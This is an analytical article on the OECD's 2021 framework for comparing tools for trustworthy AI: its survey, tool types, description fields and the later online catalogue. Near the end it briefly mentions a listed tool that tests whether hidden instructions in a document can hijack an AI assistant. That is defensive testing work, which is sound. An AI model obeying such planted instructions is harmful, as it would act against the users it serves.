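# The OECD's 2021 framework for comparing tools for trustworthy AI

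## The survey and expert review behind the framework

*Tools for Trustworthy AI* is a policy paper that sets out a common framework for describing and comparing tools for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI). Such a tool may be a program that tests a model for bias, a guideline for managing risk or a free online course. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based forum where 38 member countries compare policies and agree on shared standards, published the paper on 28 June 2021 as No. 312 in its Digital Economy Papers. The framework sorts tools into three types and describes them along seven dimensions, and it later became the basis of a public online catalogue. The OECD did not design the framework to judge whether a given tool is good or complete.

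The paper is No. 312 in a series that the OECD uses for policy reports, which one of its committees officially declassifies, and for occasional working papers that share early knowledge. It is a policy report, and the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which is made up of government representatives, approved it on 15 April 2021. However, according to the foreword, the expert group agreed on the draft on 5 May, three weeks after the approval. The committee's approval gives the paper some official standing but places no obligation on governments or companies.

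### The OECD AI Principles

The tools are meant to help people apply the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), better known as the OECD AI Principles. Ministers adopted it on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the first signatories as the 36 countries that were then OECD members, plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD (2021) counted 46 adhering countries by September 2021. A Recommendation is not legally binding, but it expresses a political commitment, and the OECD expects adhering governments to do their best to carry it out.

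Five of the ten principles are recommendations to governments, on matters such as research funding and labour markets. The other five are values-based and apply to everyone who builds or runs AI systems. In their 2019 form they were:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should bring good outcomes for people and the planet.
- Human-centred values and fairness: AI systems should respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with safeguards that let a human intervene.
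- Transparency and explainability: people affected by a system should be able to understand its outcome and challenge it.
- Robustness, security and safety: systems should function properly, and their makers should keep them traceable and manage risks systematically.
- Accountability: those who develop and operate a system should answer for its proper working.

The OECD has since revised the text of the Principles twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that generative AI falls under it. On 3 May 2024 it added passages on misinformation, misuse, environmental sustainability and the means to override, repair or shut down a system that causes harm. The Principles had 47 adherents by then, including the European Union (OECD, 2024). The 2024 revision also moved traceability and risk management from the robustness principle to the accountability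 principle. This matters for reading the older survey data, because a risk management guideline that someone filed under robustness in 2020 would fit more naturally under accountability today.

Principles this general do not tell a developer how to apply them. By 2021 many people had proposed ways to do so, but the OECD wrote in the paper, and again in its short summary, *From principles to practice*, that these efforts were scattered and that information about the tools was often sparse, hard to find and cut off from international policy discussions. It did not measure how scattered the efforts were. Later evidence gives the general complaint some support. In a report to its Council, the OECD (2024) found that some adhering governments still struggled to apply the values-based principles, chiefly because they had trouble turning such high-level statements into practical measures. The finding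 concerns governments rather than software teams, but it suggests that the 2021 paper addressed a real difficulty without removing it.

### The working group

The OECD's digital policy committee decided in July 2019 to set up a Network of Experts on AI, and the network first met in Paris on 26 and 27 February 2020, according to the OECD's meeting record (2020). It is an informal advisory body. Murray explains in *The OECD Network of Experts on AI* that member countries and the European Commission nominate experts, as do four bodies that represent business, trade unions, civil society and the internet technical community. The network split into three working groups, and the one on implementing trustworthy AI, with 58 members in 2020, wrote the 2021 framework of tools for making AI systems trustworthy. Another group worked on a separate framework, which the OECD (2022) published the following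 year, for classifying AI systems by their data, model, task, economic context and effects on people and planet.

Three people chaired the tools group: Adam Murray of the US State Department, who also chaired the whole network; Carolyn Nguyen, director of technology policy at Microsoft; and Barry O'Brien, who handled government and regulatory affairs at IBM. The members included the German Trade Union Confederation and the unions' advisory committee to the OECD, academics from Oxford, Pisa and INSEAD, civil society representatives, two standards bodies, and officials from countries as far apart as Japan, Egypt and Slovenia. Others came from Google, Facebook, DeepMind and OpenAI. So the group knew the tools at first hand, and a fair number of its members worked for organisations that make such tools.

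In a concept note of 17 June 2020, the OECD group asked which approaches offer the best balance of cost and benefit, whether indicators could show if an AI system is in line with the Principles, and what a framework should contain to point people to the right tool for their context. The paper published a year later deals mostly with the last question, and the survey largely explains why.

### The 2020 survey

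The group designed and launched its survey in June 2020 and planned to collect answers until mid-August. The OECD invited organisations to submit "practical use cases", such as system development processes, principles and codes of conduct, software tools and technical research. Respondents had to be directly involved in the work they described or know it well, either from using it or from research with the organisation behind it. The work had to be in place or in deployment, but it did not have to be finished.

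The group received 75 submissions. Private companies sent 51% of them, multistakeholder groups 13%, the technical community 11% and the public sector 7%. The remaining 18% came from "other" organisations; the OECD gave no separate figure for universities, unions or civil society. Respondents most often placed their work in the policy areas of innovation (43%) and science and technology (38%). They also marked which of the values-based principles their initiative served and which stages of the AI system lifecycle it covered, from planning a system to running it.

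| What respondents marked | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| **Principle** | |
| Transparency | 61% |
| Fairness and human-centred values | 60% |
| Accountability | 43% |
| Robustness and safety | 40% |
| Inclusive growth | 29% |
| **Lifecycle stage, from first to last** | |
| Planning the system | 56% |
| Collecting and processing data | 49% |
| Building and interpreting the model | 55% |
| Testing that it works as intended | 50% |
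| Putting it into use | 53% |
| Running and monitoring it | 49% |

Respondents could choose several answers, so the shares add up to far more than 100%. The principle shares sum to 233%, or a little over two principles per submission on average. The lifecycle shares sum to 312%, or about three of the six stages. The best-covered and worst-covered stages differ by only five or six submissions, too few to indicate a gap in the market. The similar shares across stages suggest that respondents saw their own work as useful across much of a system's lifecycle.

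The differences between principles are harder to attribute to chance. Transparency drew about twice as many submissions as inclusive growth. A plausible reason is that an engineer can write software that explains a prediction or measures bias, but it is much less clear what a toolkit for inclusive growth would compute. The survey data cannot confirm this, because nobody asked respondents why they had built one kind of tool rather than another.

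The OECD reports percentages of 50%, 38% and 30%, but no whole number of submissions out of 75 rounds to any of these. A total of 80 would reproduce nearly every figure. *What are the tools for implementing trustworthy AI?*, an OECD blog post by the group's leaders, refers to "over 75" responses, so perhaps a few late or duplicate entries stayed in some of the counts. The discrepancy is minor, but the figures are best read as approximate.

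The larger limitation is that the respondents were volunteers. The OECD did not draw a sample from any list of organisations, and it reported no response rate. Seventy-five varied examples are quite a lot for finding out what kinds of initiative exist, including kinds that the people designing a framework had not thought of, but they cannot show how common each kind is. The 60% of submissions that concerned fairness cannot be taken as fairness's share of all trustworthy-AI work, and the public sector's 7% share may only mean that few public bodies heard about the survey or had time for it. The OECD noted that a sizeable proportion of the technical tools came from large companies such as IBM, Google and Microsoft. All three had staff in the working group, so the group's contacts may well have influenced who answered.

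The survey also provides little evidence of whether the initiatives worked, because respondents were describing their own and had good reason to describe them favourably. The requirement that work be in place or in deployment sensibly excluded plans, but it probably also excluded projects that organisations had tried and dropped.

### The expert review

The group also had experts review the submissions. It gave each participating expert a random set of six to eight initiatives and asked them to rank the initiatives by relevance to the AI Principles, on a scale from "not so relevant" to "very relevant"; to assess the initiatives' common strengths, weaknesses and gaps; and to suggest ideas for further analysis and for international co-operation. Experts could not review their own organisation's submissions.

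The experts completed 254 reviews, an average of 3.4 per submission. If each reviewer finished the assigned set, between 32 and 42 experts took part, a good part of the group. Random assignment kept them from picking initiatives they already liked. The ban on reviewing one's own organisation removed the most obvious conflict of interest but left subtler ones, since an employee of one large technology company could still review a rival's toolkit.

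Three or four reviewers per submission is a reasonable check on whether an initiative is relevant to the Principles, but would be weak support for a ranking by quality. The OECD did not publish such a ranking, the relevance ratings, or any measure of how far the reviewers agreed with one another. The exercise led to an observation that the experts repeated in their comments, that they could not validly compare initiatives so different in kind.

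### From initiatives to tools

Suppose, for example, that a reviewer receives a software toolkit that checks models for bias, an account of using AI to detect fraud, and a submission drawing attention to a report on an issue in AI ethics. Asking which of them best supports fairness makes little sense. Another organisation can run the toolkit on its own model. The fraud account describes what somebody achieved with AI, which may be interesting but gives the organisation nothing to reuse.

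The submissions varied partly because the group had asked for "use cases" and had listed codes of conduct and technical research alongside software. It received all of these and sorted them into three categories: tools, which are already somewhat formalised and which others can reuse; use cases, which describe how someone applies AI to a particular goal; and other documents and reports. It then built the framework on the tools alone and defined them as "instruments and structured methods that can be leveraged by others" to put the Principles into practice.

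The decision to limit the framework to reusable tools was the most consequential in the process. It was reasonable, because such tools can be compared on shared features such as who made them, whom they are for, and what it takes to run them. But it meant setting aside accounts of real deployments, from which a reader might learn how the Principles fare under pressure from deadlines and budgets. The group planned to add case studies of the tools in use later. The decision also means that the survey percentages describe all the submissions, including fraud detection systems and reports, rather than just the tools on which the framework is based.

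A reusable tool does not necessarily work the same way everywhere. *Implementing the OECD AI Principles* (Evgeniou and Boza, 2022) draws on structured interviews with seven companies for Business at OECD, which represents business at the organisation. The interviewees repeatedly said that no one method fits all cases. Meta had expected to follow a single procedure when it developed its "Why Am I Seeing This" feature for Facebook users, but ended up with a different method for each case. Evgeniou was a member of the working group and the companies were describing their own products, so these findings are hardly independent confirmation. Still, they fit the group's choice to record the context a tool suits and to leave out any overall score.

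Besides using the survey, the group put the draft framework through several rounds of expert testing and added research from three outside sources: the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative whose secretariat the OECD hosts; a standards forum linked to the engineering association IEEE; and Arizona State University, where researchers were building a database of non-binding AI rules. The group's plans became more ambitious over time. In June 2020 it had promised a report illustrating some useful initiatives and had said expressly that this would not be a comprehensive catalogue. By the time the paper appeared, the group had defined what counted as a tool, set fixed fields to fill in for each one, and was planning a live public database.

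## Three types of tool and seven dimensions of description

The working group sorted reusable tools into three types, depending on whether they address the AI system, how an organisation runs or what people know.

A technical tool addresses a problem in an AI system by technical means, for example by detecting bias, explaining predictions or defending a model against attack. IBM's AI Fairness 360, a typical example from the paper, is an open-source toolkit with about 70 metrics for testing a model or dataset for bias and 10 algorithms for reducing it.

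A procedural tool guides how an organisation works. Microsoft's Datasheets for Datasets helps dataset creators document their data so that people who later train a model on it know what they are using. With Denmark's Algorithm Test, a company answers six questions about bias and six about transparency, then receives recommendations for improvement.

Educational tools inform or train people who build, use or are affected by AI. Finland's Elements of AI, for example, is a set of free online courses that teach the general public the basics of AI and its impacts.

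| Type | Kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Technical | Software toolkits; technical documentation; technical certification; technical standards; product development and lifecycle tools; technical validation tools |
| Procedural | Guidelines and governance frameworks; codes of conduct for particular sectors; collective agreements; tools for managing risk; product development and lifecycle tools; standards, certification and documentation for processes |
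| Educational | Training programmes and teaching materials; awareness and capacity building; guidance on inclusive design; processes for managing change |

The types differ in who makes the tools. Companies made 10 of the paper's 11 technical examples, including three each from IBM and Google, but only four of the 11 procedural ones. The other procedural examples come from trade unions, public bodies in Denmark and the UK, and the engineering association IEEE. The OECD chose these examples as illustrations, so they cannot establish a pattern. The difference is plausible, though, because bias-testing software takes engineers to write, while guidelines for introducing AI at work depend more on the workforce's trust.

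### Where the types overlap

The types overlap. Product development and lifecycle tools, which support a team through building and running a system, come under both the technical and the procedural type. Documentation, standards and certification each have a technical version and a process version. Google's Model Card Toolkit and IBM's AI Factsheets 360 both help a developer set out the main facts about a model, yet the OECD lists Google's as technical and IBM's as procedural. Anyone looking for ways to document a model would have to search both types.

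The paper lists the Negotia AI Governance System, a Norwegian project led by trade unions, as both a procedural and an educational tool. According to the OECD's catalogue entry *Negotia AI Governance System*, the project gives unions, workers and managers the means to govern algorithms in the workplace, and aims in part to improve workers' understanding of them. Both labels are therefore reasonable, but when the OECD tried out the framework, it counted Negotia as educational only.

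The types still overlapped in late August 2026, when the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* listed a risk management framework under all three and an Irish handbook on high-risk AI in policing and border control under two. Australia's GovAI platform had two entries, one educational and one technical. The overlap does little harm to people searching for a tool, and may even help them find it, but it makes counts by type hard to interpret because one tool can add to several totals.

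### The 25 fields

The type of approach is one of 25 fields, which the framework groups under seven dimensions. Nineteen of the fields have set answers, usually including "other". The options below are the main ones, slightly shortened.

| Field | Main answer options |
|---|---|
| **1. Description** | |
| Name | Free text |
| Link | An up-to-date document |
| Description | Brief summary of the tool and its purpose |
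| **2. Origin** | |
| Organisation | Free text |
| Stakeholder group | Academia, trade union, private sector, civil society, technical community, public sector, intergovernmental organisation |
| Country | International, OECD countries, or particular regions or countries |
| Date of publication | Date of the first version |
| Contact email | Not for public use |
| **3. Categorisation** | |
| Type of approach | Technical, procedural, educational |
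| Type of tool | 18 kinds, from software toolkits to training programmes |
| **4. Scope** | |
| Technology platform | Platform neutral, platform specific, multi-platform |
| Target stakeholder group | Same groups as for origin |
| Primary and secondary policy area | 20 areas, such as health, employment and finance |
| Geographical scope | International, OECD countries, or particular regions or countries |
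| Target users | Technical developers, data scientists, executives, HR managers, government agencies, all employees |
| Impacted stakeholders | Employees, consumers, regulators, management, specific policy communities |
| Lifecycle stages | Any of six stages, or all of them |
| **5. Alignment with principles** | |
| Relevance to international AI principles | A grade for each of 11 items |
| **6. Adoption potential** | |
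| Maturity | Project stage, in development, running code, implemented in one project, implemented in several, no longer relevant |
| Degree kept up to date | No updates planned, periodic review, always up to date |
| Degree of free use | Subscription, one-time fee, free to use, open source |
| Required resources | A grade each for IT skills, domain expertise, data, IT infrastructure, operational infrastructure and financing |
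| Stakeholders involved | IT employees, operations employees, all employees, unions, clients, suppliers, government agencies |
| **7. Implementation incentives** | |
| Expected benefits | Lower risk of system failure, lower cost, faster implementation, better results, easier scaling, responsible implementation |
| Enforcement mechanisms | Ombudsman, ethics board, certification, enforcement body, regulation, reporting frameworks, collective agreements |

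The description and origin dimensions identify the tool and its maker. They record the maker's stakeholder group, so a user can see whether guidelines for workplace AI come from an employer or a union. Categorisation covers the type and kind of tool. Scope has the most fields and separates the people who operate a tool from the people it affects. For example, a data scientist may run a bias test on a system that decides which consumers get a loan.

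The alignment field requires 11 grades. Five cover the values-based principles and five cover the recommendations to governments, so the maker of a bias toolkit also has to grade its relevance to matters such as international co-operation. The remaining grade, for "human agency and oversight", comes from outside the OECD AI Principles. The OECD took it from the European Commission's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, published in 2019, and added it late, "for completeness". Under this requirement, AI should help people make informed decisions and should remain under human oversight. Oversight may mean that a person can step in on individual decisions, monitors the system as it runs, or decides whether to use it at all.

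The OECD's principle on human-centred values already mentioned human intervention, but only as one safeguard among several concerns. Adding a separate grade for oversight gave tools built for that purpose a grade of their own. The same reasoning would have justified a grade for privacy, which the Commission also treats as a separate requirement, but the OECD did not add one.

Adoption potential covers a tool's cost, the resources needed to run it and its maturity. The maturity option "running code" applies only to software, which suggests that the group had toolkits in mind when it wrote the list. Implementation incentives cover why an organisation might adopt a tool and whether anything enforces compliance.

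### Facts and judgements

Anyone can look up a tool's name, maker, country, publication date, platform and licence, but most of the scope fields need some interpretation. For example, two people might reasonably disagree on whether a bias toolkit belongs to model building or to testing.

Relevance to the principles and required resources are graded by judgement. The two fields together contain 17 grades, and the OECD set no threshold between "medium" and "high". Expected benefits are forecasts, and every option on the list is favourable. The framework has no field for risks or known weaknesses. The group planned to cover those in case studies added later, along with the resources a tool had actually required.

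### A worked comparison

The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT) and Denmark's Data Ethical Dilemma Game illustrate how the fields work. The OECD's catalogue page, *The LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT)*, describes a software library for measuring and reducing bias in large machine-learning systems. An analyst supplies a dataset with each person's outcome and group, such as men or women, and LiFT calculates how far the groups differ. It can also run a permutation test, which essentially shuffles the group labels many times to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one. Another component adjusts a finished model's scores so that qualified people from different groups have the same chance of ranking well. The Danish game also deals with responsible AI, but by presenting small and medium-sized businesses with common ethical dilemmas about data.

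Entries with an asterisk are examples of answers a maker might give. The others are based on the catalogue page, the paper or the OECD blog post about the framework.

| Field | LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit | Data Ethical Dilemma Game |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and group | LinkedIn, private sector | Danish government, public sector |
| Country | United States* | Denmark |
| Date of publication | August 2020 | 2020* |
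| Type of approach | Technical | Educational |
| Type of tool | Software toolkit | Awareness building* |
| Technology platform | Platform specific (Apache Spark) | Platform neutral* |
| Target stakeholder group | Private sector* | Private sector |
| Policy area | Digital economy* | Industry and entrepreneurship* |
| Geographical scope | International | National |
| Target users | Data scientists, technical developers* | Executives, all employees* |
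| Impacted stakeholders | Consumers* | Employees, consumers* |
| Lifecycle stages | Data collection, testing* | Planning and design* |
| Relevance to fairness | High* | High* |
| Relevance to human agency and oversight | Low* | Medium* |
| Maturity | Implemented in several projects | Implemented in several projects* |
| Degree kept up to date | Periodic review* | Periodic review* |
| Degree of free use | Open source (BSD 2-Clause licence) | Free to use* |
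| IT skills | High* | Low* |
| Domain expertise and data | Medium or high | Medium or high |
| Financing | Low or medium | Low or medium |
| Stakeholders involved | IT employees* | All employees* |
| Expected benefits | At least two, including better results* | At least two, including responsible implementation* |
| Enforcement mechanisms | None explicit | Explicit, kind unspecified |

A firm of 15 people that buys its recruitment software from a vendor could quickly rule out LiFT, because the firm is unlikely to have a Spark system (software for processing very large datasets across many computers) or staff who could write code for one. The game would suit the firm better. An online platform with millions of users and a data science team might well choose LiFT, and the open-source licence would let its engineers adapt the code.

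Other rows are less helpful. The OECD reports that all seven tools in its trial, including the game, need medium or high levels of domain expertise and data. A game designed to raise awareness in small businesses seems unlikely to need much data. Perhaps the tools' makers understood the question in different ways. Some may have counted a company's knowledge of its own data practices, for instance.

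The answer in the field on updating can also become outdated. LiFT's code last changed on 13 May 2023, according to a record made about a year later by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A maker who chose "periodic review" in 2020 may have sincerely planned to keep updating the tool. But the framework includes the date of a tool's first version and not its latest, so readers couldn't tell from the answer that work had stopped.

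The maturity entry is better supported. *LiFT* (Vasudevan, 2020) discusses lessons from deploying the toolkit at LinkedIn. This shows use at scale, but LinkedIn's use of its own tool is weak evidence of how easily another company could adopt it.

### The trial on seven tools

The OECD tested the framework by filling in the fields for seven tools. Three were technical: LiFT, Google's Model Card Toolkit and IBM's Adversarial Robustness 360 Toolbox, which tests models against attacks such as tampering with the training data. Two were procedural: Datasheets for Datasets and IEEE's ethics certification programme for autonomous systems. Two were educational: the Danish game and Negotia.

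In the blog post, the group's leaders described the same exercise with only four tools, one each from a company, a technical association, a government and a union-led coalition. The paper's three extra tools came from Google, IBM and Microsoft, so private companies supplied four of the seven.

Most of the tools were free to use or open source, and all but the two educational ones had international reach. Each had at least two expected benefits, most often a lower risk of system failure. Five of the seven tools were highly relevant to human-centred values and to accountability.

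However, representatives of the organisations that made the tools supplied these classifications, and the OECD calls the resource grades subjective. Makers are well placed to state a tool's licence or platform but are less reliable judges of its relevance. Four of the seven tools were rated highly relevant to the recommendation on building human capacity and preparing for changes in the labour market, but only two of the seven were educational. The other five were three software toolkits, a documentation method and a certification programme. The makers of at least two of these must have given their own tools the high rating, which seems generous.

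In the trial, makers of quite different tools were able to complete the form. The OECD reported no second set of grades from anyone independent of the makers, so the trial could not show how consistent the answers are. Even two outsiders grading the same seven tools would have given some idea of how much the grades depend on who fills in the form.

Only three tools, the IEEE certification programme, Negotia and the Danish game, had explicit enforcement mechanisms. Certification is itself a form of enforcement, and a union-led system could plausibly rely on collective agreements. It is less clear what would enforce a game, and the OECD does not explain this in its discussion of the trial. None of the three technical tools had an enforcement mechanism, so a company can get a poor result from a bias test and change nothing unless a law or its own rules require it to act.

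### Why the framework does not rate quality

The framework helps users judge whether a tool fits a given setting, what skills and money it requires, and under what licence terms they can use it. It does not help them judge whether the tool works. The OECD left that out on purpose, although the paper's phrase "to date" leaves open a later change. The catalogue pages carry a disclaimer that the OECD has neither vetted nor endorsed the tools.

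According to the OECD's summary of the paper, the framework will help practitioners determine how well a tool supports the Principles, but the relevant field records only how closely the tool's maker thinks the tool relates to them. A bias test can be highly relevant to fairness and still miss most of the bias in a system.

There were good reasons for leaving quality out. No single measure of success fits both a software library and a game or online course, and testing each tool properly would have needed staff and data that a volunteer expert group did not have. Ratings would also have been awkward for a group with members from IBM, Google and Microsoft. But without ratings, a listing by a respected international body can look like approval. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, warn that ineffective tools of this kind can create a false sense of confidence.

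The gap matters most when the tools are similar. A data scientist is much more likely to have to choose between LiFT, AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn than between LiFT and the Danish game. All three are open-source technical toolkits from large companies that measure bias in machine-learning models, and many of the set fields would be the same for each. The platform might decide the choice, since LiFT needs Spark. Otherwise the data scientist would have to find out which definitions of fairness each toolkit uses, because a model can give two groups equal approval rates and still make more mistakes about one of them. The framework has no field for these definitions, so the data scientist would need to read the documentation and try the toolkits on real data.

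## How the catalogue applies the framework and who uses it

The 2021 paper ended with a plan to turn the framework into a live public database on the OECD.AI website by the end of 2022. The OECD hoped that good information would attract users, who would give toolmakers a reason to keep their entries current. The database became the Catalogue of Tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI. It follows much of the plan, but an automated process now adds many of the technical tools, and ChatGPT fills in some of the fields in their entries.

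| | Plan in 2021 | Catalogue in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who submits tools | The organisations that made them | Makers, third parties and an automated process |
| Checks | OECD staff vet entries for accuracy and neutrality | OECD staff review submissions, but a disclaimer denies any vetting |
| Review | Twice a year | Twice a year |
| Removal | After two years without a response or update | After two years without an update |
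| Automatic collection | An option for filling in some information | In use for software, with ChatGPT labelling some fields |
| Users' experiences | Case studies at a later stage | Use cases of up to 1,000 words, each linked to a tool |
| Metrics | None | A separate section |

### Launch and growth

The best evidence for the catalogue's launch date is a presentation from 6 December 2022, *OECD & Trustworthy AI* (Perset, 2022), which listed the launch for "December 2022 or January 2023" and marked the date as still to be confirmed. Perset was well placed to know, because she had worked with the group as a member of the OECD Secretariat, the organisation's permanent staff. The catalogue therefore probably opened around the turn of the year, roughly on schedule. The dates on the earliest entries don't establish the month, because the OECD could have loaded tools before it opened the site.

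The OECD is still adding tools to the catalogue. The first 20 entries on its list in mid-November 2026 had upload dates between 12 October and 12 November, whereas the first 20 in late August went back to 3 June. New entries may have been arriving faster in the autumn. But the OECD also removes entries, so the additions alone do not show the catalogue's size or growth rate.

The upload date is also an unreliable indicator of a tool's age. TrustLLM, a toolkit for testing the trustworthiness of language models, entered the catalogue in October 2026, two years after its creators presented it at a conference.

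### How a tool enters the catalogue

A tool's maker or a third party can submit it through an online form. The OECD asks for a description of at most 80 words, the tool's background and objectives, and at least one link, such as a website or code repository. The contributor then fills in sections on the tool's type, usage rights, origin, scope, ease of adoption and incentives, most of which come from the 2021 framework. Contributors also state their relationship to the tool. OECD staff review the submission before publishing it.

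In the automated route, a program retrieves AI-related repositories from GitHub, a website where developers share code, then classifies them and submits them to the catalogue as technical tools. It selects repositories by their numbers of stars, which work like bookmarks, and forks, which are copies other developers make to work on.

The OECD gives two different popularity thresholds in its FAQ. It describes most of the catalogue's technical tools as GitHub projects in the 99th percentile for forks and stars, but later gives the threshold for retrieval as the 90th percentile for each AI principle. If 2,000 repositories dealt with fairness, about 20 would meet the first threshold and about 200 the second. The two figures could both be correct if the OECD measured the first against all AI repositories and the second within each principle, but it doesn't say whether it did.

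Either threshold is a practical way to cut a huge number of repositories to a list people can browse. Ranking within each principle also gives less popular subjects, such as inclusive growth, a chance to appear. But stars and forks measure attention. They favour older projects and those from well-known companies, and a bias toolkit can collect thousands of stars without anyone checking how much bias it finds.

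ChatGPT then fills in fields such as the relevant principles, the tool's purpose, its lifecycle stages and its target users. The labels are reviewed afterwards, but the OECD does not say who reviews them or how often a label is corrected. In 2021 the group considered automatic collection only as a way to fill in information in advance. A program can copy a tool's name or licence quite safely, but most of the fields that ChatGPT labels require judgement.

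Using ChatGPT to label the tools is not necessarily worse than asking their makers. ChatGPT is not selling any of the tools, and it can apply the same instructions to hundreds of them, whereas each maker in the 2021 trial decided alone what "high" relevance meant. But it relies on what a project's developers have written, so exaggerated claims could still inflate the labels. An independent check of a few dozen entries would show how serious the problem is.

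Mistakes could also spread beyond the catalogue. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (2026) used the whole catalogue as a dataset and adopted the OECD's labels without recoding the entries. The paper lists this as a limitation.

### What the OECD checks

The OECD gives conflicting accounts of how it checks submissions. In the FAQ, it says its Secretariat vets them "to ensure accuracy and objectivity", but in a disclaimer at the foot of the same page, it says the tools "are not vetted or endorsed by the OECD or its member countries". In separate disclosures, the OECD says it asks contributors to verify their own information and does not independently verify its accuracy, completeness or validity.

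Staff most likely check whether an entry is relevant, clear and neutral in tone, but do not test the tool or confirm its maker's claims. Some entries from autumn 2026 fit this reading. The entry for xsoft comply, a Korean kit for recording what AI systems do, states that it is an early-stage product and does not certify compliance. Another entry describes a checklist based on a list of security risks from OWASP, and states that OWASP has not endorsed the checklist. Companies seldom volunteer such caveats in their marketing, so OECD staff may have added them or asked for them. Such editing is useful, but readers still have to look elsewhere to find out whether a tool works.

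The upkeep rules are close to the 2021 plan. Twice a year the OECD encourages organisations to submit new initiatives and update their old ones, with help from bodies that represent business, trade unions and civil society. It removes an initiative that goes two years without an update. It is unclear whether the maker has to update the tool or only the entry. If updating the entry is enough, LinkedIn could keep its fairness toolkit listed by confirming the details without resuming work on the code. The rule is even harder to apply to software the OECD found on GitHub, since the developers may not know the entry exists. The OECD's FAQ has no figures for removals, so it is hard to tell how strictly the OECD enforces the rule.

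### Changes since 2021

The OECD describes the catalogue's taxonomy as "largely based" on the 2021 framework. Contributors now also state a tool's objectives, which none of the framework's 25 fields recorded. The 2021 paper had grouped only its examples of technical tools by objective (fairness, transparency, explainability and robustness). The new field helps because the OECD AI Principles are broad. For example, transparency and explainability form a single principle, but a document describing how a model was trained meets a different need from a program that explains one of the model's predictions.

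Some entries are missing labels. In the November list, only five of the 20 newest tools showed a lifecycle stage and four showed no country, although the tools' own pages may contain more. Someone who filters by a field will miss suitable tools whose contributors left it blank.

The OECD also added a section for metrics, which are formulas or methods for measuring a property of an AI system. One common metric, the demographic parity difference, is the gap between the rates at which two groups receive a favourable outcome. If a lender approves 60% of men and 45% of women, the difference is 15 percentage points. A tool may calculate many metrics. A beginners' bias-auditing program that entered the catalogue in November 2026 uses Microsoft's Fairlearn to calculate the demographic parity difference.

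The catalogue's section on metrics partly makes up for the lack of a field for definitions of fairness. A data scientist choosing between Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360 could look up the metric that suits the decision and then check which toolkit calculates it.

Anyone can submit a metric, and the OECD also collects them automatically. It names Papers with Code, a website that linked research papers to their code, as its source. According to Coursera, that site shut down in July 2025, though its data remains public. A copy of the FAQ from July 2026 still named it as the source. The OECD can use the archived data for older metrics, but it needs another source for metrics in newer papers.

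The third addition is a place for users' experiences. The catalogue calls these use cases, but unlike the use cases in the 2020 survey, each one describes applying a listed tool, for example using a transparency tool in fraud prevention. The OECD asks users to write in a neutral tone, cover both benefits and issues, and compare the tool with any others they tried. The comparison is probably the most valuable part of the form, because it could help someone choose between similar tools, which the framework's fields do poorly. Users can describe their experiences with metrics on a similar form.

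The meaning of "tool" has also broadened. The group's 2021 definition covered only instruments and structured methods. On the current submission form, a tool is an "instrument, method or resource", and in the FAQ the OECD extends the term to almost anything that helps make AI more trustworthy.

The entries from summer 2026 show how far this goes. Some would have fitted comfortably in 2021, such as a program that detects and reduces bias and an Irish handbook on high-risk AI in policing. AI Energy Score, which rates the energy efficiency of models, is newer in subject but clearly helps people assess AI systems. Others are AI systems or services in their own right:

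- Amazon Nova Premier is a general-purpose AI model. According to its entry, Amazon evaluated it for risks such as help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.
- FlowMS analyses meter readings to find unusual water use in Amazon's buildings.
- ALIA provides language models for Spanish and Spain's co-official languages.
- Fuel iX lets companies connect their own systems to a library of language models.

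FlowMS, the most telling case, applies AI to a particular goal, as do the fraud detection systems that the working group left out of its framework. Its inclusion could be justified because the first OECD principle covers benefits to the planet, but that reasoning would admit almost any useful AI system. The Nova Premier entry has a different problem. It is for the model that Amazon evaluated, not for Amazon's method of evaluating dangerous capabilities, which could well help another developer.

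Most of the newest entries in November were closer to the original idea. Thirteen of the 20 were technical and seven procedural, and one of the technical tools was also labelled educational. They included benchmarks, a dataset of harmful and safe responses, and a checklist on data protection law in Qatar. Many dealt with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. One tests whether hidden instructions in a document can hijack an AI assistant. Another, TrustedMCP, gives grades from A to D to the connectors that agents use to reach outside software, though the OECD itself does not rate the tools it lists.

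### Documented uses

The catalogue's most obvious use is finding a tool, and several organisations direct practitioners to it for that purpose. AI Singapore, a national AI programme, recommends it on its learning site. The RAI Toolkit, another collection of resources on responsible AI, presents it as a one-stop shop in *OECD Catalogue of tools and Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) cites it in a footnote as an example of help for people who develop and use AI. These referrals show that people who advise practitioners know about the catalogue, but not whether anyone has used it to choose a tool.

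Governments and research bodies use the catalogue to share their own collections. In June 2023 the UK government launched its Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, a set of case studies on how organisations check that their AI systems are trustworthy. The OECD later announced that the catalogue would include these case studies. This arrangement brings the UK's examples to more readers and gives the OECD the practical accounts that the working group had wanted since 2021.

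The AI Standards Hub, a British project, contributes part of its database to the catalogue. Khullar explains in *AI Standards Hub makes its AI standards available on the OECD Catalogue* that the Hub is adding published standards that focus on AI. It leaves out standards still under development and those on neighbouring subjects such as cybersecurity and software engineering. This keeps the selection relevant, but a company preparing for the EU's AI Act may also need to follow the draft standards that European bodies are writing to support the Act, which it would have to find in the Hub's full database.

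Other partners include the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the European Commission, Partnership on AI and an institute at the University of Tokyo. This range of partners gives the OECD access to many collections, though a partner's name on the website does not show how much it contributes.

The clearest use in policy came just before the catalogue opened. The U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council's *TTC Joint Roadmap on Evaluation and Measurement Tools for Trustworthy AI* (2022) adopted the OECD's definition of tools, including the three types. The United States and the EU also planned a shared public repository of metrics and methods, which could add to the OECD's work. Their plan was stricter than the catalogue in one respect, because they intended to set criteria for including metrics and for evaluating tools. The roadmap is good evidence that officials found the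 OECD's vocabulary useful, but weaker evidence for the full framework, since it did not adopt the seven dimensions.

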